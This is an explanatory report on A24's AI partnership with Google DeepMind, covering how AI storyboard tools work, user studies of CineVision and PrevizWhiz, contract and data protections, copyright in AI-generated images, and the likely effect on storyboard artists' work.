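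A director would still need to edit the list. A language model learns from existing writing, so its first suggestion will probably be conventional, such as a wide shot followed by closer shots of whoever is speaking. That may suit a simple conversation, but many of A24's directors are known for less predictable choices.

### From a shot list to a picture

The software then turns each entry into instructions for an image model. The system in *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026) combines the visual content, camera angle, shot size, character, style and depth of field (how much of the picture is in focus) into one written prompt.

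Many image models use a method called diffusion. During training, developers add random noise, like the static on an old television, to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, software starts with pure noise, removes some of the noise the model predicts, and repeats this step until a clear picture remains. *PrevizWhiz* (Hu, Brudy and colleagues, 2026) describes a previsualization tool that takes 20 steps to make each image.

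The written description guides every step. In a common version of the method, the model makes one prediction with the text and another without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

noise to remove = prediction without text + strength × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

At a strength of 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary prediction using the text. A higher strength makes the picture match the description more closely, but a very high strength can make it look unnatural.

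PrevizWhiz uses image models from the FLUX family, which Martin Scorsese has also used to storyboard scenes for his next film, according to The Next Web. These models can draw an attractive panel from one sentence, but a storyboard is harder because its panels must also be consistent with one another.

### Keeping people and rooms the same

An image model given the same text produces a different picture when it starts from different noise. In *CineVision*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for a man in a denim jacket at dusk. The shade of denim and the sky were different each time, so a director would have to tell the costume department which jacket was right.

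One remedy is to give the model a reference picture of each character along with the text. Another is to train a small add-on to the model using several pictures of the same character. PrevizWhiz used add-ons of this kind and also outlined each person in the frame, so that the model applied each character's description only inside that character's outline. This addresses one of the difficulties for artists listed in *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025), that models make mistakes when a prompt describes several people. The add-ons worked less well in wide shots and when something hid part of a character.

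A written description rarely gives the exact position of every object in a room. In PrevizWhiz, the user therefore starts by building a rough 3D scene, with simple shapes for furniture and basic figures for the actors, and places a camera in it. The computer calculates how far every visible surface is from the camera, and the image model uses these distances as a guide. If the user moves the camera to the other side of a table, the table stays in the same place in the room.

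The user also decides how closely the finished picture follows the rough scene. PrevizWhiz has four settings for this, which combine two adjustments. Skipping some of the early steps limits how much the model can change the original image, and stronger distance control keeps objects closer to their original positions.

| Setting | Early steps skipped, out of 20 | Strength of distance control | What stays the same |
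|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 0.7 | Colours, style and layout |
| Faithful | 1 | 0.7 | Most colours, and the layout |
| Flexible | 0 | 0.7 | Layout |
| Loose | 0 | 0.3 | Neither colours nor exact layout |

After that, the director revises the panels. Redoing a whole picture to fix one detail can spoil parts that were already right, so PrevizWhiz lets the user brush over a small area and describe what should go there. DeepMind's researchers had developed similar local edits for *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. In CineVision, the director instead selects some frames, changes the lighting or costumes from menus, and compares the new versions with the old ones.

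### An example with six shots

Suppose a script contains a short scene in a kitchen. Dan is cooking when his sister Ruth comes home with the shopping. She tells him that she is moving out, leaves her door key on the table and goes. A language model might suggest these six shots, using a floor plan with camera positions A to E:

| Shot | Action | Shot size | Camera position | Movable props |
|---|---|---|---|---|
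| 1 | Ruth comes in while Dan cooks | Wide | A, in the corner by the fridge | Pan, shopping bag |
| 2 | Dan turns round from the stove | Medium | B, beside the table | Pan |
| 3 | Ruth tells him she is leaving | Medium close-up | C, beside the stove | Shopping bag |
| 4 | Ruth waits for an answer | Over Dan's shoulder | D, 1.5 metres behind Dan | None |
| 5 | The key lies on the table | Close-up | C, with the camera tilted down | Key |
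| 6 | Ruth goes, and Dan picks up the key | Wide | E, in the corner opposite A | Key |

The key is on the table in shot 5 of the list, but no earlier shot includes it. Software could find this gap with a simple rule that every prop must either be in the room at the start or arrive with somebody. The director could have Ruth put the key down in shot 3, or might prefer the audience to discover it when Dan does, so the software should point out the gap and not fill it automatically.

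The picture for shot 5 would look normal on its own. A careful person might compare all six panels and notice that the key is missing from the first four, but image models often add or omit small objects, so its absence could just as easily be a drawing error. The list shows that nobody has planned how the key gets there.

The camera position in Shot 4 would be impossible in a real kitchen. Dan leans back against the stove, which is 60 centimetres deep and stands against a wall. A camera 1.5 metres behind him would be 90 centimetres past the surface of the wall. On a studio set, the crew might remove that wall. In a real kitchen, Dan would have to step forward, or the crew would have to move the camera closer and use a wider lens, which would change how the shot looks.

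An image model can draw shot 4 anyway, because it doesn't need a place to put a camera. In *aivs*, Arrow (2026), a developer whose software turns screenplays into AI video, describes a related problem with video. In one of his scenes, a man comes out from behind a car's engine. Leaving the staging to the video model can produce "a man walking through a car", he writes. His software now plans the shots and makes a still image of the start of each one. A language model then inspects that image before the video model adds movement.

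The list also shows that the kitchen scene needs five set-ups. A set-up is one arrangement of the camera and lights, and crews usually film all the shots from one set-up together because changing it takes time. Shots 3 and 5 share position C with a small adjustment, but only shot 6 uses position E. From there, the camera would face the corner where the crew had been working for shot 1, so they would have to move their equipment and light that side of the room. Filming shot 6 from position A would reduce the total to four.

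A director might still prefer the view from position E because Dan could look lonelier from that side, and this might be worth another set-up. The director could see the shot in the panel and the extra work for the crew in the list.

Ordinary software could run all these checks without generative AI if it had an accurate list and floor plan. A language model mainly saves people the work of making the list, and it can make mistakes. If it left the key out of both shot 5 and shot 6, the software would find no gap. If the floor plan put the wall in the wrong place, the camera check would be useless. Someone would still have to compare the plan with the script and the real room.

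A24 hasn't said whether its tool will make checks like these, and not all published tools do. CineVision doesn't give a focal length or camera height for its pictures, and it doesn't check continuity automatically. A cinematographer has to turn the pictures into a shot list by hand and then check details such as whether two characters seem to be looking at each other.

### What happened when filmmakers tried similar tools

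Wei and colleagues tested CineVision with 24 people, who worked in pairs as director and cinematographer. Only six had more than a year's experience in the film industry, and the other 18 were amateurs who had tried making short films or videos. Every pair had 50 minutes to storyboard the same six lines of dialogue, in which a man asks a woman whether they made the wrong choice years ago.

Four pairs used CineVision, four typed prompts into the image generator DALL-E 3, and four drew by hand. CineVision begins by finding stills from existing films that match the script. The pair then changes the setting, light, faces and clothes, mostly by choosing from menus. Afterwards, the participants rated the experience from 1 to 7:

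| Average rating | CineVision | DALL-E 3 | Drawing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure (lower is better) | 1.75 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.75 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 2.25 | 3.13 | 5.00 |
| The method saves time (higher is better) | 6.00 | 4.75 | 4.38 |
| My partner understood my intentions (higher is better) | 6.50 | 5.12 | 4.13 |
| The method would work well (higher is better) | 5.75 | 4.38 | 5.38 |

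The differences among the three groups were statistically significant in every row except the last, where they could easily be due to chance. People using DALL-E 3 spent much of their time rewriting prompts and generating new images because they couldn't control the results. That supports Belsky's view that there are better ways to use AI than typing a description and trying again.

The study is less useful for comparing AI with professional storyboarding because the people drawing by hand were directors and cinematographers, mostly amateurs, and some could barely draw what they meant. A production with a storyboard artist wouldn't have that problem. The researchers wrote that CineVision reduced mental demand, but the difference in their results was not significant. They also reported faster work, although the measurements they describe are questionnaires, not completion times.

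Hu and colleagues, most of them at the software company Autodesk, tested PrevizWhiz with more experienced people. Eight were filmmakers or other creative professionals, and two were specialists in 3D or animation. They had one to 15 years of experience, averaging seven. In a session of up to two hours, each person made previews of two scenes. In the first, a man walks into his bedroom, and in the second, he talks to a woman on a pavement before she crosses the street.

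The participants gave the tool a median rating of 4, apparently out of 5, for creative control and 5 for speed compared with traditional methods. They gave it a median of only 3 for how well the result matched what they had imagined. Seven of the ten preferred the Faithful setting for images, and seven preferred videos that followed their planned movements closely. Most of these professionals wanted the AI to add detail without changing their plan, which fits what Belsky has said about preserving creative control.

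But the tool couldn't always do that. Props, lighting and costumes changed between shots, even on the stricter settings. One participant said the results were "not very controllable" and that the team wouldn't dare promise them to clients. Another thought polished previews would help with grant applications, because it takes a lot of imagination to look at "3D dolls". A third said rougher pictures were good enough for colleagues. A24 may not need polished panels if its directors use them mainly with their own crews.

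The speed ratings are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers had already built the rough 3D scenes and added some cameras. Directors working on their own films would have to build such scenes or find someone to do it. Participants also had help available throughout the session, and the study had no comparison tool.

Both studies probably underestimate what a new tool could do in late 2026. CineVision used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, and PrevizWhiz used a small video model because it was faster. With DeepMind's current models, A24 Labs could probably keep faces and clothes more consistent. But neither study followed a film into production, and better models alone wouldn't show whether the tool helps during filming. A more convincing test would have directors plan similar scenes with the tool and with a professional storyboard artist, film both versions,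 and record how much they had to change on set.

### How different can it be from prompted generation?

In *A24 Fans in Meltdown After It Enters AI Partnership With Google*, Landymore doubted Belsky's promise, pointing out that A24 Labs was already working on AI-generated storyboards. The research tools partly support this doubt. CineVision has menus, but it turns the director's choices into prompts. PrevizWhiz has a form for the style, mood and background, and a language model expands the entries into a longer prompt. The director types less, but written instructions still guide the image model.

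The more important difference is how many decisions the director makes before the model draws anything. A director who builds a rough corridor in 3D has already chosen the ceiling height, and a strict setting should keep it. That gives the director much more control than a typed description would, even with the same image model.

That control takes work. Directors in the PrevizWhiz study liked the simple 3D scenes, but they wanted to spend more time on the finished images and normally left technical tasks to other people. Kane Parsons was willing to plan *Backrooms* in Blender himself, without generative AI, but many directors wouldn't want to learn 3D software. A24 Labs could make its tool as easy to use as typing a sentence, but the model would then have to make more of the choices. If the tool requires a detailed plan of every room, directors may give the job to an assistant or stop using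 it.

The tool probably includes an image model, since reports describe it as using AI to generate the storyboards themselves. A24 could avoid image models by having a language model write the shot list and using ordinary 3D software to show the scene with plain grey figures. This would still be useful for finding impossible camera positions.

Belsky can probably keep his promise if he means that directors won't have to type a description and hope for a good result, but it will be much harder if he means that the underlying technology will be different. Menus and floor plans wouldn't change the minds of filmmakers who object to generative AI itself. A demonstration would help other filmmakers decide. They could ask for a lower ceiling in one panel, then check whether the actors, the furniture and the rest of the storyboard stayed as the director had planned them.

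## What protects the films, the data and the directors' control?

Press reports of the Google deal included assurances that Google would get no access to A24's content library or data, and that the deal was not about intellectual property (IP) or training data. Filmmakers would also keep full creative control, deciding what their films contain and which tools they use.

Google's announcement includes no protections for the films, the data or the directors' control. It says A24's filmmakers could shape technology "in service of their vision", which describes an aim but doesn't limit what Google may do. The assurances come from news reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources.

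A24 has said a little more under its own name. The parts of Sophia Shin's statement that TheWrap quoted concern the studio's influence over new tools and don't mention data. Shopifreaks' newsletter item *A24 defends its Google DeepMind AI partnership after fan backlash* (2026) summarises what she told Wired at greater length, and reports that A24 has no plans to turn its existing IP into generative AI tools. A named spokesperson's statement is better evidence than an anonymous briefing, but this summary is second-hand, and A24 could change its plans.

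| Assurance | Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google gets no access to A24's content library or data | Variety, quoted by Den of Geek; similar wording in The Next Web | Whether "data" includes material that A24 and Google create together |
| The deal is not an IP or data-training deal | One unnamed source, in Rooprai and Chmielewski | Who owns the new tools, and whether Google can train models on feedback |
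| A24 has no plans to turn existing IP into generative AI tools | Sophia Shin, summarised by Shopifreaks | Later plans, and scripts or designs for new films |
| Filmmakers keep full creative control | The same unnamed source, in Rooprai and Chmielewski | Who decides if A24 and a director disagree, and whether a director can refuse the tools |

A research contract almost has to cover IP, because the companies must settle who owns what they invent. The unnamed source probably meant that A24 was not licensing its films and characters to Google, whereas Disney had agreed to a licensing deal with OpenAI. Republic World's *Google Is Getting Into Film Production With AI as DeepMind Partners Oscar-Winning* gives the remark this meaning by changing "intellectual property" to "intellectual property licensing".

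### Finished films and unfinished work

Variety reported that the deal doesn't give Google access to "A24’s content library or its data". "Its" could refer to A24 or to the library. The Next Web used the narrower meaning, referring to the "existing film and television library or its content data".

The narrower meaning, that Google gets neither the finished films nor the files stored with them, is more likely. The broader meaning, that Google gets none of A24's data, can't be literally true, because Google says it will get feedback from A24's filmmakers, and feedback is data.

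The Next Web concluded that Google cannot train models on A24's catalogue. Even if Google can't use copies from A24's library, its models may still have learned something from A24's films. TechYes' *Google deepmind a24 studio ai partnership*, a repost of an article from The Verge, noted that Google trains its models on publicly available internet data. A24 puts its trailers on YouTube, which Google owns. Closing the library to Google wouldn't remove any trailers, stills or fan clips from data Google had already collected.

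A24's finished films are also its least secret material, since anyone can watch them. The script or monster drawings for a film two years from release would reveal much more to an outsider. The partnership will probably involve such material, because a storyboard tool needs a script or at least a description of the scene.

Suppose a director spent an afternoon using such a tool on the kitchen scene with Dan and Ruth. The system might store the script pages, a sketch of the room, several rejected panels, corrections to the ones the director kept, and a log of what the director clicked and typed and when. None of this would come from A24's library. If the tool ran on Google's computers, Google would have to process all of it, even if it never trained a model on it.

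A24 hasn't said where its tool runs, but the company gets access to DeepMind's infrastructure, so at least some of the work probably happens on Google's machines.

### How feedback can improve Google's products

Google can benefit from a director's criticism without training a model. If several directors complain that a table moves whenever they change the camera angle, a researcher can add a control that keeps the furniture in place. Google could then put the same control into Flow, its public filmmaking tool, unless the contract prohibited it.

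DeepMind could also use the rejected panels to test new models. Researchers might collect 100 scenes that an earlier model drew badly, have two new models draw them, and release whichever made fewer mistakes. The panels wouldn't change the numbers inside either model, so Google could truthfully say it had not trained on them. But A24's directors would have helped Google choose the model its other customers use.

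A further method does involve training. Each time a director keeps one panel and rejects another, the software can record the choice. Developers can use many such choices to train a separate model, called a reward model, which gives every picture a score. A common formula turns the scores of two pictures into a prediction:

chance that the director prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

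The constant e is about 2.718. The formula gives a 50% chance that the director chooses A if the pictures have equal scores, and about 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the directors' choices as well as possible. The developers then adjust the image model to produce pictures that score highly. The training data would include storyboard panels and directors' decisions but no A24 film. Someone could still say that this was not a data-training deal if they meant only films, but a director whose rejected panels were used to train the model might disagree.

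Corrections can teach a model more than simple choices can. If a director repaints Ruth's coat, the before and after images contain both the mistake and the right answer. Google has already used artists' comments in a similar way to adjust a model for *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*.

A24's directors would make far fewer choices than the users of a public tool, so the records of what they clicked probably wouldn't change a large model much. Their detailed explanations of what was wrong would be more useful.

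No Film School raised the worry that filmmakers would be training Google's AI "for free" by using it. That could happen even if Google had no access to A24's library, and the reported assurances don't rule it out. It also described a much more speculative scenario, in which A24 replaces a director with AI after a decade of such learning. Storyboard corrections could teach a model a lot about framing, but little about how to get a good performance from an actor.

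### The contract terms that matter

Software contracts often have a feedback clause, which lets a company use customers' suggestions without paying for them. The risk to A24 depends on how its contract with Google defines feedback. A comment that the camera is too high reveals little, but if the definition includes the panel attached to the comment, Google might also be able to use a picture from an unreleased film.

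A confidentiality clause would stop Google from showing A24's scripts to outsiders, but it might not stop Google from training on them privately. The contract would need to limit how Google uses the material, including for testing, as well as who sees it. A ban on training alone would let DeepMind keep A24's panels for comparing models.

Some confidentiality agreements include a residuals clause, which lets employees use whatever they remember. Such a clause would matter here because researchers from the two companies are working side by side. A DeepMind researcher can't forget how a director solved a difficult scene, and it would be unreasonable to ban that researcher from similar work for years. A24 could still require plots, characters and designs to stay secret.

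The contract should also set a date for deleting scripts, pictures and logs. Deletion works best before training, because removing a picture from storage doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

Character add-ons like those in PrevizWhiz need their own rule. If A24 Labs trained an add-on on designs for a new film's heroine, anyone with the file could generate more pictures of her. A24 could keep such files itself and delete them when the production ends, but it would need Google's agreement if they were stored on Google's computers.

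A24 might be able to accept all these terms without asking its directors. In the United States, writers usually transfer the copyright in a script to the production company when they sell it or write it on commission. The company can then decide who else may use the script, unless the writer or director has negotiated a limit. A director who wants to keep a script away from Google would need A24 to promise not to share it, since the director isn't a party to A24's contract with Google.

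### Does the studio or the director have creative control?

The reports differ on who keeps creative control. Rooprai and Chmielewski wrote that filmmakers do. Kay reported that A24 "retains full creative control of its own growth", which sounds more like a promise of independence for the company than for its directors. According to Shopifreaks' summary, both A24 and its filmmakers keep control. nss magazine's *Will A24 movies now be made with AI*, which drew on The Hollywood Reporter, attributed control to "human authors" and added that the tools would help behind the scenes without actively intervening in the finished product.

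All these versions are mainly assurances that Google won't interfere. They don't settle what happens when A24 and a director disagree.

A director's control over a film depends on their contract. The strongest protection is final cut, the right to decide which version of the film the studio releases. Studios usually reserve it for directors with a lot of bargaining power. Other directors who work under the Directors Guild of America's main agreement get time to prepare their own version, and then the studio can change it. A24 has a reputation for leaving directors alone, but its contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how many of its directors have final cut.

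Final cut also gives a director little control over which tools are used. A director with final cut could still find that another department had used AI to plan the film. Union rules on AI may help some of these directors, but an individual contract could settle the matter more clearly.

The tools were optional in June 2026, but only as a matter of studio practice, which doesn't give directors a right to refuse them. A director with that right could turn the tools down without losing money or time on the schedule, keep the rest of the crew from using them on the film, and keep the film's scripts and drawings out of the research. A24 has not published terms on any of these points.

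The right to refuse the tools would matter most to new directors. Kane Parsons made A24's biggest hit and could probably refuse any tool. Someone making a first film might hesitate to reject software that the studio had helped to build, especially if the studio hadn't yet approved the budget.

An investor can also affect creative control without changing anything in a film. The Next Web pointed to Amazon, which dropped a nearly finished film about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, days before Google's announcement. The reported reason was that the film portrayed OpenAI badly while Amazon had a $50 billion investment tie with the company. A24 might similarly hesitate over a film that attacked Google. However, Google probably owns only a small part of A24, and there is no sign that it has influenced which films the studio makes.

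### Copyright in AI-generated storyboards

Copyright in the United States protects work by human authors. The U.S. Copyright Office published its main report on how this applies to AI output in January 2025, as announced in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*. The Office received more than 10,000 comments for its AI study, and about half addressed this question, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*.

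The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). Its example was a generated picture of a cat in a robe. The picture included what the prompt specified, but the model determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand that didn't belong there, according to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes someone the author.

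This conclusion applies to the technology generally available at the time, so the Office could change its mind if users gained more control. However, it saw no need for a new law, and the law firm Reed Smith reported that the Office considers existing legal doctrines adequate for deciding these cases.

People can still get copyright when they do more than write prompts. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) explained that protection is possible where a person's own work remains perceptible in the output, or where someone selects, arranges or modifies the output with enough originality. If a director draws Ruth in the doorway and a model adds colour and shading, copyright still protects the director's drawing as far as it shows in the result. A director who only types "a woman leaves her key on a kitchen table" would probably have no copyright in the picture. A rough 3D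 scene falls between the two, and protection may depend on how much of the director's layout is recognisable in the panel.

A storyboard can have some copyright protection as a whole even if its individual panels have none. In a similar case in 2023, the Copyright Office accepted Kris Kashtanova's copyright in the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and in the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not in the individual images, which came from the AI image generator Midjourney.

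The courts have not changed this position. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had created on its own. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal and that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question later. Thaler's case concerned a picture without a human author, so it doesn't show how much a director would have to add to claim copyright.

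For most storyboards this hardly matters, because the studio sells the film, not the drawings. If a crew builds the kitchen and films two actors in it, people have created the footage, whatever software drew the storyboard. The Copyright Office says using AI to assist a human author doesn't take away the copyright in the author's work.

Whether a generated image has copyright matters more when the image reaches the screen. Suppose a monster in an A24 film came straight from an image model. The film would still have copyright in its script, photography and editing, but a rival might be able to copy the monster's appearance. A24 would also have trouble stopping other companies from selling toys of it. A studio therefore has a commercial reason to have artists redesign generated images before using them in a film.

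A storyboard can cause the same problem if the costume department or the effects team copies a design from it. A24 could reduce the risk by recording what the model generated and what its own artists changed.

Weak copyright in the panels also makes the contract with Google more important. If nobody owns the copyright in a generated panel, A24 may be unable to use copyright law to stop Google from training on it. It would then have to rely on the contract, or on the fact that the panel reveals part of a protected script.

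### Could Google alter A24's films?

On the day of the announcement, the filmmaker and actress Justine Bateman warned A24's directors on X to prepare "to have your films altered against your wishes", Den of Geek reported. She cited *The Wizard of Oz* at Sphere as an example, writing that Google had put executives' faces into a crowd and removed the director's choices about focus.

To alter a finished film and show the result, a company needs the copyright owner's permission, a good copy of the film, and sometimes the consent of the director or the actors. Warner Bros. cooperated with Google on *The Wizard of Oz*. The reported A24 deal gives Google neither a licence to change A24's films nor access to its library. A small shareholding wouldn't provide either, because the copyright belongs to the company, not its shareholders.

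On the available evidence, Bateman is wrong about what this deal allows, but she is right that many directors have little protection. American law gives film directors no general right to stop a copyright owner from changing their work. French law protects them more. In 1991 France's highest civil court sided with John Huston's heirs, who objected to the showing of a colourised version of his film *The Asphalt Jungle* on French television.

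The more realistic danger is that A24 itself might alter a film. It could do so where it owns the rights and the director's contract allows it, and it could hire Google or another company for the work. This was already true before Google invested, but the partnership might make alterations cheaper if later projects produce editing tools as well as storyboards. A24 would risk its reputation among directors, and that risk probably protects films better at present than anything the two companies have announced.

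Films that A24 only distributes are harder to alter. The producers often keep the copyright and license the film to A24 for certain countries or a number of years. A24 would normally need their permission for major changes, and it couldn't give Google rights it didn't have.

### Disclosures that would make the assurances checkable

The companies could publish the relevant clauses without revealing the price of Google's shares or the details of any research. The most useful disclosures would be:

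- the contract's definitions of "library", "data" and "feedback", including whether the exclusion covers films that A24 has not yet released;
- whether Google can use scripts, sketches, rejected panels, corrections and logs for training, for testing or to design other products;
- where A24 and Google store this material, who can see it and when they delete it;
- who owns the tools, the improvements to Google's models and any add-ons trained on a film's characters;
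- the standard wording that A24 offers to directors who want to refuse the tools or keep their work out of the research;
- whether a director must agree before A24 or Google alters a finished film.

Outsiders would also need evidence that Google was following the terms. An independent auditor with access to Google's training records could check whether they included A24's files. Testing a model without those records wouldn't be enough, because it might produce something very like a shot from *Backrooms* after training only on a trailer, or might have trained on the film even if it couldn't reproduce the shot.

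Duke Sanford School of Public Policy's *AI the film industry post production* proposes that the Motion Picture Association, which runs the American age-rating system, should also publicly rate films by how much AI their makers used. A film that used AI for repetitive production tasks would get a lower rating than one with whole sequences of generated images. The Copyright Office already asks people who register a work to identify AI-generated material that is more than trivial, but this wouldn't normally include a storyboard that never appears in the film.

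An AI rating could cover storyboards if the association asked studios about planning as well as the finished film. But directors still couldn't learn from the rating what Google had kept. A24 could address this by giving the director a written record at the end of each production, listing the tools the crew used, the files that went to Google, and the date Google deleted them.

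## What could the tools do to storyboard artists' jobs?

The reported assurances protect A24's films and directors, but neither company has publicly promised anything to storyboard artists. A24's tool could take over some of their drawing. How much paid work they would lose depends on what else directors hire them for and on whether their unions can limit how studios use AI.

### What storyboard artists do besides draw

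A storyboard artist turns a script and a conversation with the director into shots. StudioBinder, which makes production software, tells beginners that this takes an intuition for storytelling as well as an ability to draw. O'Reilly's handbook *Professional Storyboarding* similarly says that an artist's value comes from their own way of solving visual problems.

In the kitchen scene with Dan and Ruth, an artist sketching the shot over Dan's shoulder might notice that the camera wouldn't fit and suggest filming him from the hall, through the door Ruth left open. That solves the problem and may also be a better shot.

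The director has to be willing to listen, and the artist has to speak up. One storyboard artist told The Animation Guild's magazine in 2020 that it took a long time to find the courage to join in at meetings, and that asking the right questions was one of the job's most valuable skills. A director can also use a language model to generate questions, and it could probably come up with the view from the hall. An experienced artist has the advantage of knowing the director and having seen which plans failed on earlier films.

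Other departments also use the panels. Artists often add notes about dialogue, camera movement and sound effects, according to Careers in Film. In animation, the effects staff use storyboards to see which shots they will have to create later, according to Kidscreen's *Storyboard artists take things frame by frame*. In live action, the art department can learn from a low-angle panel that the set needs a ceiling. A generated panel could be used the same way, but only if somebody noticed the angle and told the art department.

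### How many storyboard artists are there?

Wheatley (2026), in *Google forms research partnership with A24 Films*, wrote that the deal could threaten the livelihoods of the about 2,000 storyboard artists Hollywood "employs". Wheatley linked the figure to a tutorial about artists' unions on StoryboardArt, a training site, but gave no year and didn't explain whom it counts. Because the tutorial is about unions, the figure may count union members, which would leave out non-union artists and include members who were between jobs.

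Many of the 2,000 storyboard artists probably work in animation. The Art Directors Guild, the union for storyboard artists on live-action films, has nearly 3,000 members, according to Piwoński (2026), in *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI*. Its members also include set designers, illustrators and other art department staff, so storyboard artists can hardly make up two-thirds of the total. A24 makes mostly live-action films, so its tool would directly affect far fewer than 2,000 storyboard artists, at least until Google or A24 offered it to other studios.

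StudioBinder describes storyboard artists' work as seasonal, with weekly pay for about nine or ten months of the year, so "employs" is also misleading if it suggests permanent jobs.

### Martin Scorsese and Black Forest Labs

Wheatley reported that Scott Belsky compared A24's plans with Martin Scorsese's use of AI storyboards. Scorsese had become an adviser to Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX image models, on 2 June 2026, about three weeks before Google's announcement.

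Scorsese, who is 83, said he had drawn his own storyboards for 70 years and had always found it hard to show a cast and crew what he saw in his head. In his statement, published in Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema*, he said FLUX let him share his ideas more clearly with his production designer, art designer and cinematographer. He compared FLUX with the 3D in *Hugo* and the digital de-aging in *The Irishman*. He also said that time before filming costs money and that the tool let his team work faster.

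Reports differ on how much Scorsese has used the tool. His statement mentions testing it on "a scene", while The Next Web reported that he used it on several scenes for his next film. TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* found it unclear whether he had used it to plan that film, *What Happens at Night*.

In a promotional video, Scorsese gives instructions for a wintry town in Eastern Europe, according to PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs* (2026). *Scorsese Embraces AI Storyboarding But Guilds Call It 'Betrayal' of Human Craft* (Sances, 2026) reported that a detailed street scene appeared within seconds. Scorsese is an awkward example for Belsky to choose, because this looks very much like prompted generation, which Belsky says A24's tools will not resemble.

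On 9 June, the Art Directors Guild accused Scorsese of "turning his back on the human artists" who had helped make his films, in a statement that The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI* printed in full. The guild argued that he was using software for work that belonged to its members under their union's jurisdiction. It also objected that generative AI depends on large amounts of copyrighted work, "likely scraped from the internet without consent", but offered no evidence about FLUX's training data.

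Individual artists were just as angry. Karla Ortiz, who worked in the art department on several Marvel films, wrote that Scorsese was throwing "every single storyboard artist he's ever worked with under the bus", according to The A.V. Club's *Boots Riley, other artists light up Scorsese for his new AI deal*. The animation director Samuel Deats questioned whether the tool was useful, since he could storyboard a shot by hand in seconds. A sketch made that quickly would be rough, though, and Scorsese wanted his colleagues to see much more detail.

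The director Boots Riley guessed that Black Forest Labs had paid Scorsese's family a lot of money. Riley gave no evidence, and the company's announcement doesn't mention payment. But TheWrap, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Scorsese met the company through BroadLight Capital, an investment firm that his manager, Rick Yorn, co-founded.

Scorsese's defenders pointed out that he draws his own storyboards. Ruimy (2026) wrote in *Boots Riley on Martin Scorsese's AI Embrace* that Scorsese has rarely hired anyone else to draw them, so nobody had directly lost a job. According to *Martin Scorsese gets backlash after endorsing 'creatively freeing' AI*, others compared AI with computer-generated effects, which the industry accepted long ago.

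Scorsese's team also tried to make peace privately. Piwoński, citing a Page Six report, wrote that the team arranged a call with the guild's president, Dina Lipton, and stressed Scorsese's long, friendly relationship with film crews. By early July the talks had stalled, and a planned second meeting had not taken place.

Ruimy is probably right about storyboards on Scorsese's own films. But a picture of a whole town contains more detail than a storyboard needs. Scorsese might once have drawn the street as a few lines with an arrow for the camera, and left the roofs, windows and snow to the production designer and an illustrator. FLUX fills in those details. He said his team would "build on" the images, but a designer may find it hard to propose a different town once the director likes the generated one. The work most at risk here may be concept illustration, which the guild's members also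 do.

His example matters more for directors who can't draw, because they are the ones who hire storyboard artists. Some may now feel freer to try software first.

### How a tool could change the amount of paid work

A tool can reduce artists' work without replacing anyone. Suppose that 100 films go into production in a year. Forty of them hire a storyboard artist for ten weeks each, and the other 60 can't afford one. These numbers are invented, but they show how differently the possible changes would affect artists:

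| What changes | Calculation | Paid weeks for artists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 × 10 | 400 |
| The tool replaces the artist on ten films | 30 × 10 | 300 |
| All 40 films keep an artist, but for six weeks | 40 × 6 | 240 |
| The other 60 films make boards with the tool and hire nobody | 40 × 10 | 400 |
| Twenty of those 60 films also hire an artist for two weeks | (40 × 10) + (20 × 2) | 440 |

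Shorter contracts do the most damage in this example, even though every artist still gets hired. A tool like A24's is also likely to shorten contracts. A director might arrive with draft panels for the whole film and ask the artist to fix only the difficult scenes. The artist would lose the weeks spent on first drafts, when it is easiest to suggest a different approach.

Storyboards made with the tools would help films that couldn't afford an artist, without taking work from anyone. They would create jobs only if some of the directors then hired an artist to improve the results, and even those jobs might not make up for shorter contracts elsewhere. Replacing the 160 weeks lost in the table's third row would take 80 two-week jobs, and there are only 60 films without an artist.

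Storyboard artists' pay is a small part of most film budgets. StudioBinder gives an average of about $115,000 a year, or roughly $2,900 a week over 40 weeks, so a ten-week contract would cost about $29,000 before benefits. That is 0.3% of the $10 million budget of *Backrooms* and 0.04% of a $70 million film. A wasted day of filming would probably cost more, so a studio like A24 has little financial reason to give up a good storyboard artist. The producer of a $500,000 film has more reason to, because the same contract would take nearly 6% of the budget.

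Ten weeks is a quarter of the artist's working year. Shorter contracts can also reduce benefits, because under most Art Directors Guild agreements, employers contribute to health and retirement plans for the people they hire.

A production can use AI and still hire a storyboard artist, as *Ancestra* did. But DeepMind supported that film partly as research, so it is a poor guide to what a producer would do with an ordinary budget.

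### What is the evidence on jobs and pay?

Nobody appears to have published figures for 2025 or 2026 showing how AI has affected storyboard artists' employment or pay. Even their normal pay is uncertain. Animation Career Review expects storyboard artists in animation to earn between the median for fine artists, $48,960 a year, and the median for multimedia artists and animators, $72,520. StudioBinder gives an average far above both but doesn't explain how it calculated it. These estimates are too far apart to show whether pay has fallen moderately.

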